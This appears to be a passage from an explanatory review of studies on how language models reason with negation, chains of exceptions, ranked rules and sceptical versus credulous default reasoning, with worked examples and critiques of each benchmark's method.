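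GPT-4's accuracy on default reasoning also varied by pattern. It answered every "yes" question correctly on five of the eight default patterns, but only 39.3% of them on the pattern that combined several defaults. LogicBench attributes that low score to the number of premises. These results are all for models from 2023 and early 2024.

### Deleting, contradicting and rewriting rules

If a model understands negation, it should give the same answer when someone rewrites "if cold, then rough" as "if not rough, then not cold". *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation* (Bao and Fu, 2025) tests this along with more disruptive changes. In the paper's worked example, Anne is green or blue, and either color makes her cold. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. The model has to label four statements (Anne is cold, rough, young, nice) as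 true or false.

Bao and Fu fine-tuned three small models, BERT-base, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, on 80 unmodified sets of rules. They then changed the rules in several ways. The rewrites used six logical equivalences, including the contrapositive and double negation, first one at a time and then two to five together. All three models got identical scores. The last column shows what a program that always printed "True" would score if every set followed the worked example.

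| Change to the rules | All three models | Always "True" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a redundant rule | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an essential rule | 25% | 0% to 75%, depending on the rule |
| Adding a contradiction | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting rules in equivalent forms | 100% | 100% |

Bao and Fu conclude that language models handle logically equivalent rewrites well but cannot adjust to missing or conflicting evidence. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to answer "True". In the worked example, every correct answer is "True" both before the changes and after every equivalent rewrite. Always answering "True" would score 25% if the deletion breaks the chain right after "cold", leaving only one true statement. (The paper's appendix instead illustrates deletion by dropping the last link, in which case always answering "True" would score 75%.) Bao and Fu describe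 the 25% as chance level, but guessing between two labels gives 50%, so scores of 25% and 0% suggest a fixed habit.

The labels are also debatable. Without the rule linking "young" to "nice", "Anne is nice" is unknown in ordinary logic and false only under negation as failure. The contradictory version adds that Anne is "not cold or not nice", and the expected answer to all four questions becomes "False". The justification in the appendix is that a cautious system would answer this way, but the appendix also lists other reasonable responses. So the models may have scored perfectly on double negation without understanding it, and the low scores do not show how a current model would handle a missing rule.

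### One-step arguments in newer models

Kean and Boix-Adsera's September 2026 study provides clearer evidence about small recent models. Its 10,720 short arguments take the four forms from the grid, and half have a negated consequent, as in "no trains are clean". In one invalid example, the premises are that any cool desk would be pink and that a particular desk is pink, and the conclusion is that this desk is cool. The models had to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid.

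Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B had nearly perfect scores with reasoning mode off. Their scores stayed high when the researchers replaced ordinary words with invented ones, so the models weren't relying on how plausible a conclusion sounded.

The researchers then looked for the part of the models' internal activity that supported these judgments. At one middle layer of Qwen3-8B, each token's state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Removing two directions from this state reduced accuracy on the arguments to about chance, while performance on multiplication, factual questions and several other tasks stayed largely intact. Removing one direction was enough in Gemma-4-12B.

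The task is narrow, though. Whether an argument is valid depends only on which part of the rule the further fact concerns, the antecedent or the consequent, and whether it affirms or denies that part. A model that can track both will get every item right without chaining rules or considering exceptions.

*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason not to assume that such results apply to all models. It tested 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, on modus ponens (valid) and affirming the consequent (invalid). The models generally continued the invalid arguments in much the same way as the valid ones. The paper argues that both the valid and the invalid conclusions are by-products of language patterns, since nothing in a base model's training rewards validity. Kean and Boix-Adsera asked their models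 for an explicit verdict, which is closer to how people use a chatbot to apply a policy.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Newer models still make errors that resemble those of 2023. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one between 37.4% and 71.1% of the time on average, across eight models.

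Two of the six question sets involve images. On the four text sets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the original answer at these rates:

| Question set and example | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA: "What is not the capital of India?" | 44.7% | 33.7% |
| RippleEdits: "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| PhantomWiki: "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" | 60.9% | 33.0% |
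| SynthWorlds: "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" | 68.4% | 65.1% |

Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. They also had usual replacements, such as one particular city for questions about capitals. They were especially likely to repeat the original answer when it was also their usual replacement.

These rates are high, but the questions are strange. Few people ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and a helpful assistant might assume a typing error and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues told the model that screened their questions not to reject any for being unusual, and they did not have people answer the questions for comparison. They also do not report whether the two closed models reasoned before answering. The results show that adding "not" to a question often does not change a model's answer, but they are much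 weaker evidence about how models handle a rule such as "if an item is not opened, refund it", where the negation has an obvious purpose.

The researchers traced the errors inside four open models. In Gemma 3 12B, one component that helps retrieve the original answer normally directs about 36% of its attention to words such as "Spain". This fell to 8.6% when the model handled "not" successfully, but only to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer. The negation had an effect in both cases, but it was too weak in the failures.

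Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found components that process negation correctly in models that answer wrongly. They attribute the wrong answers to attention in the late layers, which competes with these components by promoting simple shortcuts. Disabling the parts responsible for the shortcuts greatly improved accuracy on questions with negation.

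Training can fix much of this. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift further from its original answer the more confident it had been in that answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on the question set used for training and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five, with little loss on general tests. The weakness was therefore not a fixed limit of the model's design.

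### Prohibitions and permissions

A model can understand a prohibition and still violate it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), negative instructions partly suppressed the forbidden output, which the paper takes as evidence that the models understood them. This result is somewhat better than the 2023 finding that an instruction could make forbidden words more likely, although the two studies tested different models.

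A model that applies a policy usually has to judge someone else's action rather than control its own words. An audit of ethical decisions by Elkins and Chun (2026), cited in the 2026 benchmark on probability operators, found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Reading a prohibition as approval is one of the worst mistakes a model can make with a policy, but these figures don't cover closed models.

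The position of "not" also matters. An employee who is "not required to attend" may stay away, but one who is "required not to attend" must stay away. Ozeki and colleagues tested models on such distinctions with 640 problems about obligation and permission. Even the best models were often inconsistent on basic steps. A model might reject the step from "it is obligatory to answer" to "it is permitted to answer", yet accept the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

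Some inconsistency may come from the wording. In one of the dataset's examples, the expected inference is from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health", and a reader could reasonably object that an obligation leaves no choice.

A second set of 480 problems used rules with "must" in the four if-then forms. Modus ponens and affirming the consequent contain no negation, while modus tollens and denying the antecedent do, so each group has one valid and one invalid form. Comparing them therefore tests negation separately from validity, and negation affected difficulty more. The comparison does not show whether the difficulty comes from the word "not" itself or from reasoning about "not required", which is harder to interpret than a plain negated fact.

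### Is negation hard on its own?

Negation no longer seems to be a problem for language models in short arguments with explicit facts. Two small models handled modus tollens and negated consequents almost perfectly without writing out any reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found no general weakness with negation in default reasoning, and the larger Llama and Qwen models in the DeReLab tests rarely changed a correct answer because of an irrelevant negative statement.

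The remaining difficulties combine negation with other demands. Yoon and colleagues' questions require the model to reject a high-confidence answer and produce another. In Ozeki and colleagues' problems, negation interacts with obligation and permission. LogicBench's dilemmas combine negation with longer rules and backward inference, but GPT-4's results depended heavily on the question format.

Negation plausibly makes long exception chains harder, because each "unless" reverses the effect of the one before it. None of these studies tests this directly, because none varies negation, the number of steps and the number of exceptions separately in a recent model that reasons before answering. A study could isolate negation by using two versions of a policy that differ only in whether they say "not opened" or "sealed". The wording alone could matter, because *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical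 Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix or with the word "not".

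## Exceptions to exceptions and rules that outrank others

Under the refund policy, a customer normally can't return an opened kettle, but if the kettle is defective, that exception no longer applies and the 30-day rule applies again. Each further "unless" in the chain can reverse the answer again. A reader who works out what each "unless" modifies can still turn the chain into a short formula, as the invented statute in *Confidently Wrong* by Simpson and colleagues shows.

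### A spacecraft statute in one formula

The statute governs who may crew a spacecraft. Four provisions deal with flight readiness, and a letter stands for the condition in each:

- A: an applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- B: an applicant aged 60 or over is exempt from that requirement.
- C: an orbital mission revokes the age exemption.
- D: an applicant with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission.

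The age exemption works only if the mission is not orbital, which is B ∧ ¬C. The exemption for veteran pilots stands on its own, so an applicant is exempt if (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D is true. Everyone else has to meet the basic requirement:

¬[(B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D] → A

"If not exempt, then A" is true in exactly the same cases as "exempt or A", so the rule becomes:

flight ready = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

Suppose a 25-year-old with 1,500 flight hours and no licence applies for a suborbital mission. A is false because the applicant has no licence, B is false because of the applicant's age, C is false and D is true. The formula becomes false ∨ (false ∧ true) ∨ true, which is true, so the applicant meets the requirement.

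Thirteen of the sixteen possible combinations of the four conditions satisfy the formula. In the other three, the person has neither the basic qualification nor 1,000 hours, and is under 60, going into orbit, or both.

The formula has almost no nesting, just three alternatives joined by "or". The hard part is deciding what the last "unless" modifies. Someone who applies it to the age exemption instead of the whole requirement will think that 1,000 hours only let people over 60 keep their exemption on orbital missions. That reading gives A ∨ (B ∧ (¬C ∨ D)), and the 25-year-old fails.

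### The errors of March 2026

Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 cases in four domains. Two domains cover real requirements for British citizenship, with 56 cases on knowledge of life in the UK and 43 on English. The spacecraft statute has 68 cases, and an invented insurance policy for construction projects has 58. They tested eight models, but only three of them on all four domains.

Each prompt contained the full text of the rules, the applicant's details as a list of labelled values, and a short general instruction. The models usually answered each case three times, and the majority answer counted. The reply format put the verdict before the reasoning, so a model that had not reasoned before replying had to give its verdict first and justify it afterwards.

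The citizenship rules have alternative routes but no exceptions to exceptions, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every case correctly. On the spacecraft statute, GPT-5.4 again had a perfect score, while Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right and Sonnet 4.6 got 62. The table lists five of the cases that at least one Claude model got wrong. Every applicant in the table qualifies, and GPT-5.4 approved each one in every run.

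| Applicant | Qualifies through | Opus 4.6, correct runs | Sonnet 4.6, correct runs | GPT-5-mini, correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | D | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | D | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Age 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Age 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | D | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
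| Dolphin, 1,200 hours, orbital | D | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

(The statute bars only one species, and it isn't dolphins.)

Simpson and colleagues call the main error "exception chain collapse" and say it occurs in rules nested three levels deep. The cases fit that description only loosely. The applicants aged 25, 59 and 22 are too young for the age exemption, so its revocation can't matter to them, and the correct answer depends only on 1,000 hours being enough. The researchers' more specific diagnosis is that most models treated the veteran exemption as if it depended on age. This fits Opus 4.6's answers for these three applicants, but it doesn't explain why the model refused the 60-year-old, who has the hours and the licence and needs no exemption. Sonnet 4.6 approved the 22-year-old and refused the 25-year-old, so no single misreading of the statute explains its answers.

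Opus 4.6's seven errors were stable at the time. Repeating each of the seven prompts ten times produced no correct answers in 70 trials. If each trial independently had a chance p of being correct, the chance of 70 failures would be (1 − p)^70, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 4.19%. But the trials were not independent, because they reused the same seven prompts with little randomness in the sampling. They show that the model was consistent on those seven cases, but are much weaker evidence of how often it would fail on new ones.

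Telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently cut these wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. Opus 4.6 now approved applicants with 499 hours, applicants with expired medical certificates, and older applicants on orbital missions. The instruction partly caused the orbital errors. The veteran exemption can be judged independently, but the age exemption depends on the mission, so a model that judges it independently will overlook the revocation. GPT-5.4 made only one error with the same prompt. Simpson and colleagues tried no other prompt as systematically, so their experiment doesn't show whether a better-worded instruction would work.

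### The reversal in April 2026

The insurance policy has a longer chain. Builders sometimes have to damage sound property to reach a defective part, and the policy excludes this "access damage". Projects worth at least £100 million get the cover back, unless the defect was in the design, and projects worth at least £500 million get it back even then. With V for the value in millions, and leaving aside the policy's other conditions, access damage is covered if:

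V ≥ 100 ∧ (¬design defect ∨ V ≥ 500)

In March, GPT-5.4 refused a claim for a design defect on a project worth exactly £500 million and approved the same claim at £800 million. The same chain of exceptions applies in both cases. The model apparently misjudged whether 500 counts as "at least 500", which is a mistake in applying one condition rather than in combining several.

By April, that error and most of the others had gone. Simpson and colleagues had meanwhile added 16 insurance cases.

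| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not retested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | not tested | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

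Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies changed their models without announcing it. That may be right, since the tests used the same model names and the same prompt, but the researchers' measurements had been wrong before. An early version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 3 out of 11 on the insurance chain because the test program had cut off some replies before the answer appeared. The corrected score was 7. Later versions reported that GPT-5.4 also scored 7 out of 11 at low reasoning effort. The researchers withdrew that finding after a repeat of the test gave 11 out of 11 and no script in the published code could reproduce the old figure. Measurement errors could also explain some of the change between March and April.

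The researchers published all of these results, including those that weaken their case. The paper originally claimed that no leading model got everything right, but by April this was no longer true for the insurance cases, on which three models had perfect scores.

### Twenty harder cases

Because the strongest models were already scoring at or near the maximum, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 more insurance cases meant to make them fail. Some put the project's value just above or below a threshold, others combine several clauses, and others look like obvious refusals but qualify because an overriding rule applies.

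| Model | Correct | Failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 20 of 20 | none |
| GPT-5.4, default setting | 19 of 20 | coverage gap |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 of 20 | coverage gap |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 of 20 | coverage gap, £499 million project |

The "coverage gap" case concerns access damage on a £200 million project where the defective part had not caused any damage by failing. The policy would normally restore cover for access damage at that project value, but the claim must first satisfy an earlier clause, which requires that the damage either resulted from the failure or was not access damage. This claim meets neither condition, so the correct answer is "not covered". All three failing configurations approved it. In March, the errors with the original general prompt had all been wrongful refusals. These approvals came from the same kind of prompt, so models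 can wrongly approve claims even without an instruction that favors exemptions.

GPT-5.4 did no extended reasoning on any of the 20 cases at its default setting and reasoned about all of them at low effort. The results differed only on the coverage gap case, and one case is far too little to establish that reasoning helped. The answer to that case also depends on the researchers' reading of how the clauses interact. The prompt's commentary on the policy describes the gap, but the author who wrote the insurance cases is not a lawyer, and no insurance professional checked them.

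*Confidently Wrong* comes from a company that offers a competing rule engine, and the company wrote the spacecraft and insurance tests itself. It scored the models against its own encoding of the rules, which is also why its engine had a perfect score. It added 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing where models went wrong. The errors are still real, and anyone can rerun the published cases, but 61 out of 68 can't serve as an estimate of how often a model misreads an ordinary statute.

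### Earlier tests with an explicit ranking

Documents can also settle conflicts between rules by ranking them, as in "federal law prevails over state law". *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a test built by a group at Google, uses invented board games to present models with facts, rules and a list of which rules take precedence. In one example, a frog builds a power plant if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined. The frog has $81 and the other two have $51 between them. A higher-ranked rule forbids the plant if the frog attacks certain fields. Nothing shows that the frog attacks them, so the first rule applies and it builds the plant.

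The frog example belongs to the harder of two kinds of conflict in the test, in which the lower-ranked rule applies and the model must first establish that the higher-ranked one does not. When the higher-ranked rule applies, the model can ignore the lower-ranked one. Similarly, a clerk can refuse a refund because of the clearance sticker alone, but must rule out everything that could block a refund before granting one. The models did slightly worse when more of the conflicts were of the harder kind.

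Kazemi and colleagues also varied how often a conflict arose at each step of the reasoning, from never to 80% of the time. The four models in that experiment, BERT, T5 and two sizes of PaLM, became less accurate with every increase. A conflict adds another rule and more facts to the text, so part of the decline may be due to length. The models sometimes chose the right label but gave an invalid proof for it, which suggests that their accuracy overstates how well they reasoned. All four are long obsolete, and the most capable, PaLM 540B, saw only a few worked examples and had no training on the task.

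A smaller test from the following year covered cases where the ranking is incomplete. *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou, 2024) rewrote problems for logic programs as sentences about an invented species, the Arkons. In one problem, with names in place of the paper's codes, Ana is typically an Arkon, Ben is typically an Arkon, and if Ana is an Arkon, then Ben typically is not. No rule contradicts the one about Ana, so she is an Arkon. Two rules now conflict about Ben and neither outranks the other, so the correct answer in the paper's logic is to conclude nothing about him either way.

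Tachmazidis and colleagues gave GPT-4o such problems in four versions each and asked it to think step by step. It failed all four versions when no conflict had a ranking, two when only some did, and none when all did. The researchers observed that the model did not accept that a statement and its negation could both be unprovable. They used one small set of rules for each type of problem, so these results come from only twelve prompts to a 2024 model. The results still suggest that recognizing that there is no ranking is different from applying one, which the spacecraft cases don't show.

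### Exceptions in long safety policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests models on policies with exceptions. The researchers, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, have no rule engine to promote. They gave models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot and asked them to list every policy rule each conversation violated. Each conversation comes with three policies. In the first, every rule applies independently. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn acceptable behavior into a violation. The third is the same kind of policy as the second, but written in the terms of a fictional framework.

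An answer counts as an exact match only if the model lists all the violated rules and no others. GPT-5.5, which did best overall on the researchers' main measure, gave exact matches for 54.0% of the basic policies, 35.3% of those with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% of the fictional ones. All ten leading models did worse on the policies with exceptions than on the basic ones, even at their highest reasoning effort.

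The policies with exceptions are also longer, averaging 28.7 rules compared with 16.1 for the basic policies, so there are more chances to make a mistake. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets a policy of n rules entirely right with probability p^n. Raising a model's score on the basic policies to the power 28.7/16.1 therefore gives a rough prediction of its score on the longer policies if their rules were no harder.

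| Model | Basic policies | Predicted for longer policies | Actual, with exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 33% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 38% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 20% | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 32% | 19.3% |

For GPT-5.5, the number of rules is enough to explain the whole decline. Grok 4.3 did much worse than predicted, so exceptions and conditions probably did cause it trouble, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than predicted. The prediction makes the crude assumption that errors are independent, but a second experiment supports the result for GPT-5.5. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already collected, its exact matches were 47.8% on the basic policies and 51.5% on those with exceptions. The exceptions added no difficulty once the model no longer had to find them and keep track of the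 whole list.

The low scores may also partly reflect errors in the labels. Other language models chose the labels by majority vote, and human experts agreed with them on over 90% of a sample. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a flawless model would fail to match all the labels on almost half of the policies averaging 28.7 rules.

More reasoning helped where rules interact. On a score that also gives credit for near matches, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 on the fictional policies, but little on the basic ones.

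### Twelve levels of priority

An exception chain can be deep without being long, and few tests vary depth alone. DeReLab comes fairly close. Sadhu and colleagues used its conversations about branching categories to measure how a model's confidence in the correct answer changed with the number of links between a new fact and the conclusion it affects. As the number of links grew, confidence fell for Gemma-4-31B (correlation −0.30) and Llama-3.1-70B (−0.21), barely changed for Qwen3-32B with or without reasoning mode, and rose slightly for GPT-5.1 (+0.13). But most of these links are category memberships, not exceptions to exceptions.

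In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins University tagged instructions with priority numbers and told models to follow the lower number in any conflict. The test has 853 tasks, with up to twelve levels of priority, and a model passes a task only if it obeys every instruction that wins its conflict. In the coding half, a model has to write a working program under conflicting instructions to indent with two spaces, four spaces and tabs. The best score in April 2026 was 42.7%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%.

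Most of these tasks also demand a lot of ordinary instruction-following, so the researchers built three sets of coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions. The first set has six levels and no conflicts, the second has eight levels and four conflicts, and the third has twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts. Across the models, accuracy fell at 11 of the 12 steps from one set to the next, and the total drop ranged from 6.8 points for a small Qwen model to 24.1 for Sonnet 4.6. The ranks alone don't explain the decline, because the harder sets also contain more losing instructions, which lengthen the prompt.

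This kind of ranking is simpler in principle than the spacecraft statute. The model compares numbers and follows the instruction with the lowest one, and an instruction that loses stays overridden. In an exception chain, an overridden rule can apply again when something defeats the rule that overrode it. Poor results on the simpler task suggest that models have trouble keeping track of many small comparisons, even when each is trivial.

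The way the prompt expresses the ranking also affected the results. When the researchers switched to a scale on which the higher number wins, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the coding tasks and Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. They also shifted the numbers on that scale by up to three without changing their order, which should not affect the results. GPT-5.4's result still switched between pass and fail on 16.4% of the tasks, though some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

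Reasoning had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort. The Claude models did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, then recovered at higher settings. With reasoning off, they had worked through the conflicts in their visible replies, but at low effort they stopped doing so.

However, longer reasoning is not a reliable sign of a better answer. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy* found that the largest Qwen model wrote about seven times as much as GPT-5.4 and ranked well below it. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tested reasoning models on comparing a legal case with precedents, using a hierarchy of relevant factors. The models scored between 64.8% and 92.1% on tasks that used the hierarchy and between 11.5% and 34.0% on a full analysis. They also used more computation on wrong answers than on right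 ones. Hard cases alone would produce that pattern, because they need more reasoning and still lead to more errors.

### When the model has to know the ranking

The spacecraft statute and the priority numbers both show the model which rule wins, but lawyers often have to supply that knowledge themselves. For example, after a legislature amends a statute, a court has to decide which version applies to a case. The new version normally does not govern earlier events, but this rule also has exceptions.

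*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on this choice. GPT-5.4 selected the correct version in 2.1% of cases without reasoning and 23.7% at high reasoning effort. But reasoning mode cut the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 29.2% to 2.0%.

Legal experts then wrote a hint that briefly explained the principle, its exceptions and how courts use newer provisions. With this hint, the reasoning version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 2.8% to 51.2%. The version without reasoning stayed below 10% with or without the hint. Much of the reasoning version's failure therefore came from missing information about which principle to apply, which the short hint supplied.

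## Rule sets that allow more than one answer

Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. These rules don't settle whether he was a pacifist. Neither group is a subgroup of the other, so neither rule is more specific, and no other rule gives one of them priority. Logicians call this example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram. Company policies can contain the same conflict. If opened goods are normally not refundable and members' purchases normally are, a member who returns an opened kettle falls under both rules, and the clerk can't tell from the policy whether to refund it.

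### Extensions, sceptical answers and credulous answers

In Reiter's notation, the two rules are:

quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

Someone who starts with the Quaker rule concludes that Nixon is a pacifist. The Republican rule then no longer applies, because "Nixon is not a pacifist" contradicts what one already accepts. Starting with the Republican rule gives the opposite conclusion and blocks the Quaker rule. Each starting point leads to one extension, a complete and consistent set of conclusions.

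Xiu and Liu (2025), in *MultiLogicNMR(er)*, give a definition that is easy to check by hand. Take the known facts and a candidate set E. Collect the conclusion γ of every default α : β / γ for which α is in E and ¬β is not. E is an extension if it contains exactly what follows in ordinary logic from the facts and the collected conclusions. If E says that Nixon is a pacifist, the Quaker rule contributes "pacifist" and the Republican rule contributes nothing. The facts plus "pacifist" give back E, so E is an extension. (This short version has a loophole, since a default of the form "if p, conclude p" could support p without any evidence. Reiter's own definition requires a derivation that starts from the facts.)

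A sceptical reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever at least one extension contains, so it accepts both "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist". No extension contains both statements, so credulous conclusions can't always be combined.

Sceptical reasoning can still reach conclusions when rules conflict. In a variant that Kirkpatrick and Sterken used, Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and doves and hawks are both politically active. If nobody is both a dove and a hawk, Nixon is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other. He is politically active in both extensions, so a sceptical reasoner accepts that conclusion.

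Xiu and Liu recommend sceptical reasoning for law, where certainty matters, and credulous reasoning for tasks such as creative problem solving. Their medical example shows that the choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. John has chest pain, which suggests acid reflux. He then turns out to be short of breath, which suggests a heart attack. A sceptical reasoner withdraws the diagnosis of reflux and is left with none. A doctor would also want the credulous answer, because a possible heart attack needs attention even if it is one of two explanations.

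### Computing an answer set by hand

In answer set programming, anyone can check a proposed set of conclusions mechanically. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, describe the standard procedure, which for simple rules comes down to five steps:

1. Guess a set S of statements that hold.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition `not x` where x is in S.
3. Strip the `not` conditions from the rules that remain.
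4. Find the least model of these rules: start with nothing and add whatever they derive until nothing new follows.
5. If the least model equals S, then S is an answer set.

Suppose a customer with a faulty kettle gets a refund (a) unless she gets a replacement (b), and a replacement unless she gets a refund:

```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
```

Two statements allow four guesses.

| Guess S | Rules left after step 2 | Rules after step 3 | Least model | Answer set? |
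|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } | both | `a.` and `b.` | {a, b} | no |
| {a} | `a :- not b.` | `a.` | {a} | yes |
| {b} | `b :- not a.` | `b.` | {b} | yes |
| {a, b} | none | none | { } | no |

The customer gets exactly one of a refund or a replacement. The Nixon diamond has the same form, with "pacifist" as `a` and its explicit negation as `b`. A program can also have no answer set. The single rule `a :- not a.` has none, because guessing { } produces {a} and guessing {a} produces { }.

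Checking one guess takes little work, but the number of possible guesses doubles with each added statement and passes a million with 20 statements. Solvers skip most guesses, although the problem remains hard in theory.

### Sceptical and credulous questions in MultiLogicNMR

Xiu and Liu's earlier test, LogicNMR, used only rule sets with a single extension. For MultiLogicNMR, a program generates random rule sets about people, with about 12 facts and 10 default rules each. The solver clingo computes all the extensions, and templates turn the rules into English. Under one rule, for example, anyone who is not gorgeous grieves, unless he is huge. The sceptical and credulous parts each have 500 test rule sets, each with three questions. The answers are "true", "false" and "unknown" in roughly equal numbers, so guessing would score about 33%.

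The table shows accuracy when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Who answered | Sceptical | Credulous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (reasoning model) | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.6% | 60.6% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 51.9% | 67.6% |
| Computer science graduate students, on a sample | 89.3% | 95.4% |

The credulous part leaves out every question whose answer is "yes" in one extension and "no" in another, so it could not include the question of whether Nixon is a pacifist. This removes the most confusing cases, which may partly explain why the credulous scores are higher.

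"Unknown" was the hardest label in the sceptical part. GPT-4o mini got 116 of 500 such questions right, which is worse than guessing, while its overall score implies that it got about 67% of the others right. Xiu and Liu suggest that models have trouble finding all the extensions. This would fit the scores, because a model that stopped after finding one extension would do well when all extensions agree and badly when they don't.

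Such a model's scores would also depend little on the total number of extensions, and results from a second test set, with 6 to 16 extensions, fit this fairly well. Its rule sets were twice as long, but o3-mini's sceptical score fell only from 51.9% to 47.3% and Gemma's from 53.6% to 49.9%, and their credulous scores rose slightly. GPT-4o mini's sceptical score fell more, by about ten points.

Some of the random rules are bizarre. Under one, a person who is not sorry is not inexpensive unless he is not sorry, so the rule can never apply. Xiu and Liu therefore had GPT-4o mini rewrite the sentences more naturally. On the rewritten rules, a version of Gemma that they had trained on the original wording dropped from 70.1% to 44.7% on sceptical questions, although o3-mini's score with worked examples rose to 55.5%. Only language models checked that the rewritten rules kept their meaning, so some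 of Gemma's drop may come from wrong labels.

Xiu and Liu mainly propose a pipeline in which a model carries out a solver's steps one by one. The scores above are for models working without this pipeline, and all five date from early 2025 or before.

### Judging one fact, checking a set and producing a set

Ren and colleagues, in July 2025, compared 14 models on three tasks with 1,000 programs each:

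- *Entailment:* is a given statement true, false or unknown? These programs have exactly one answer set.
- *Verification:* is a given set an answer set of the program? The wrong sets differ from a correct one by a single fact.
- *Computation:* produce any one answer set.

An answer to the computation task counts as correct only if the whole set is right. The table gives results for programs in formal notation. The last column covers real programs, such as logic puzzles and scheduling problems.

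| Model | Entailment (F1) | Verification (F1) | Computation | Computation, real programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.52 | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 25.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.97 | 0.79 | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| o3-mini | 0.98 | 0.86 | 60.0% | 26.4% |
| o4-mini | 0.97 | 0.80 | 64.5% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 81.7% | 14.9% |

Some of the drop from entailment to computation follows from the scoring. An answer set contains about 22 facts on average. The program states about 14 of them, so the model has to derive about 8. If each model derived facts as reliably as its entailment score indicates, and its errors were independent, DeepSeek-R1 would get about 83% of the sets entirely right and o3-mini about 87%. DeepSeek-R1's actual score of 81.7% is very close to this prediction, but o3-mini's is well below it, so producing a set must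 have given o3-mini some additional difficulty.

DeepSeek-R1's computation score fell to 29.7% when the same programs were written in English. Another model, GPT-4o mini, had to convert each answer into a standard format before scoring. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that English answers are harder to match with the official ones, so DeepSeek-R1's errors may not fully explain the low score.

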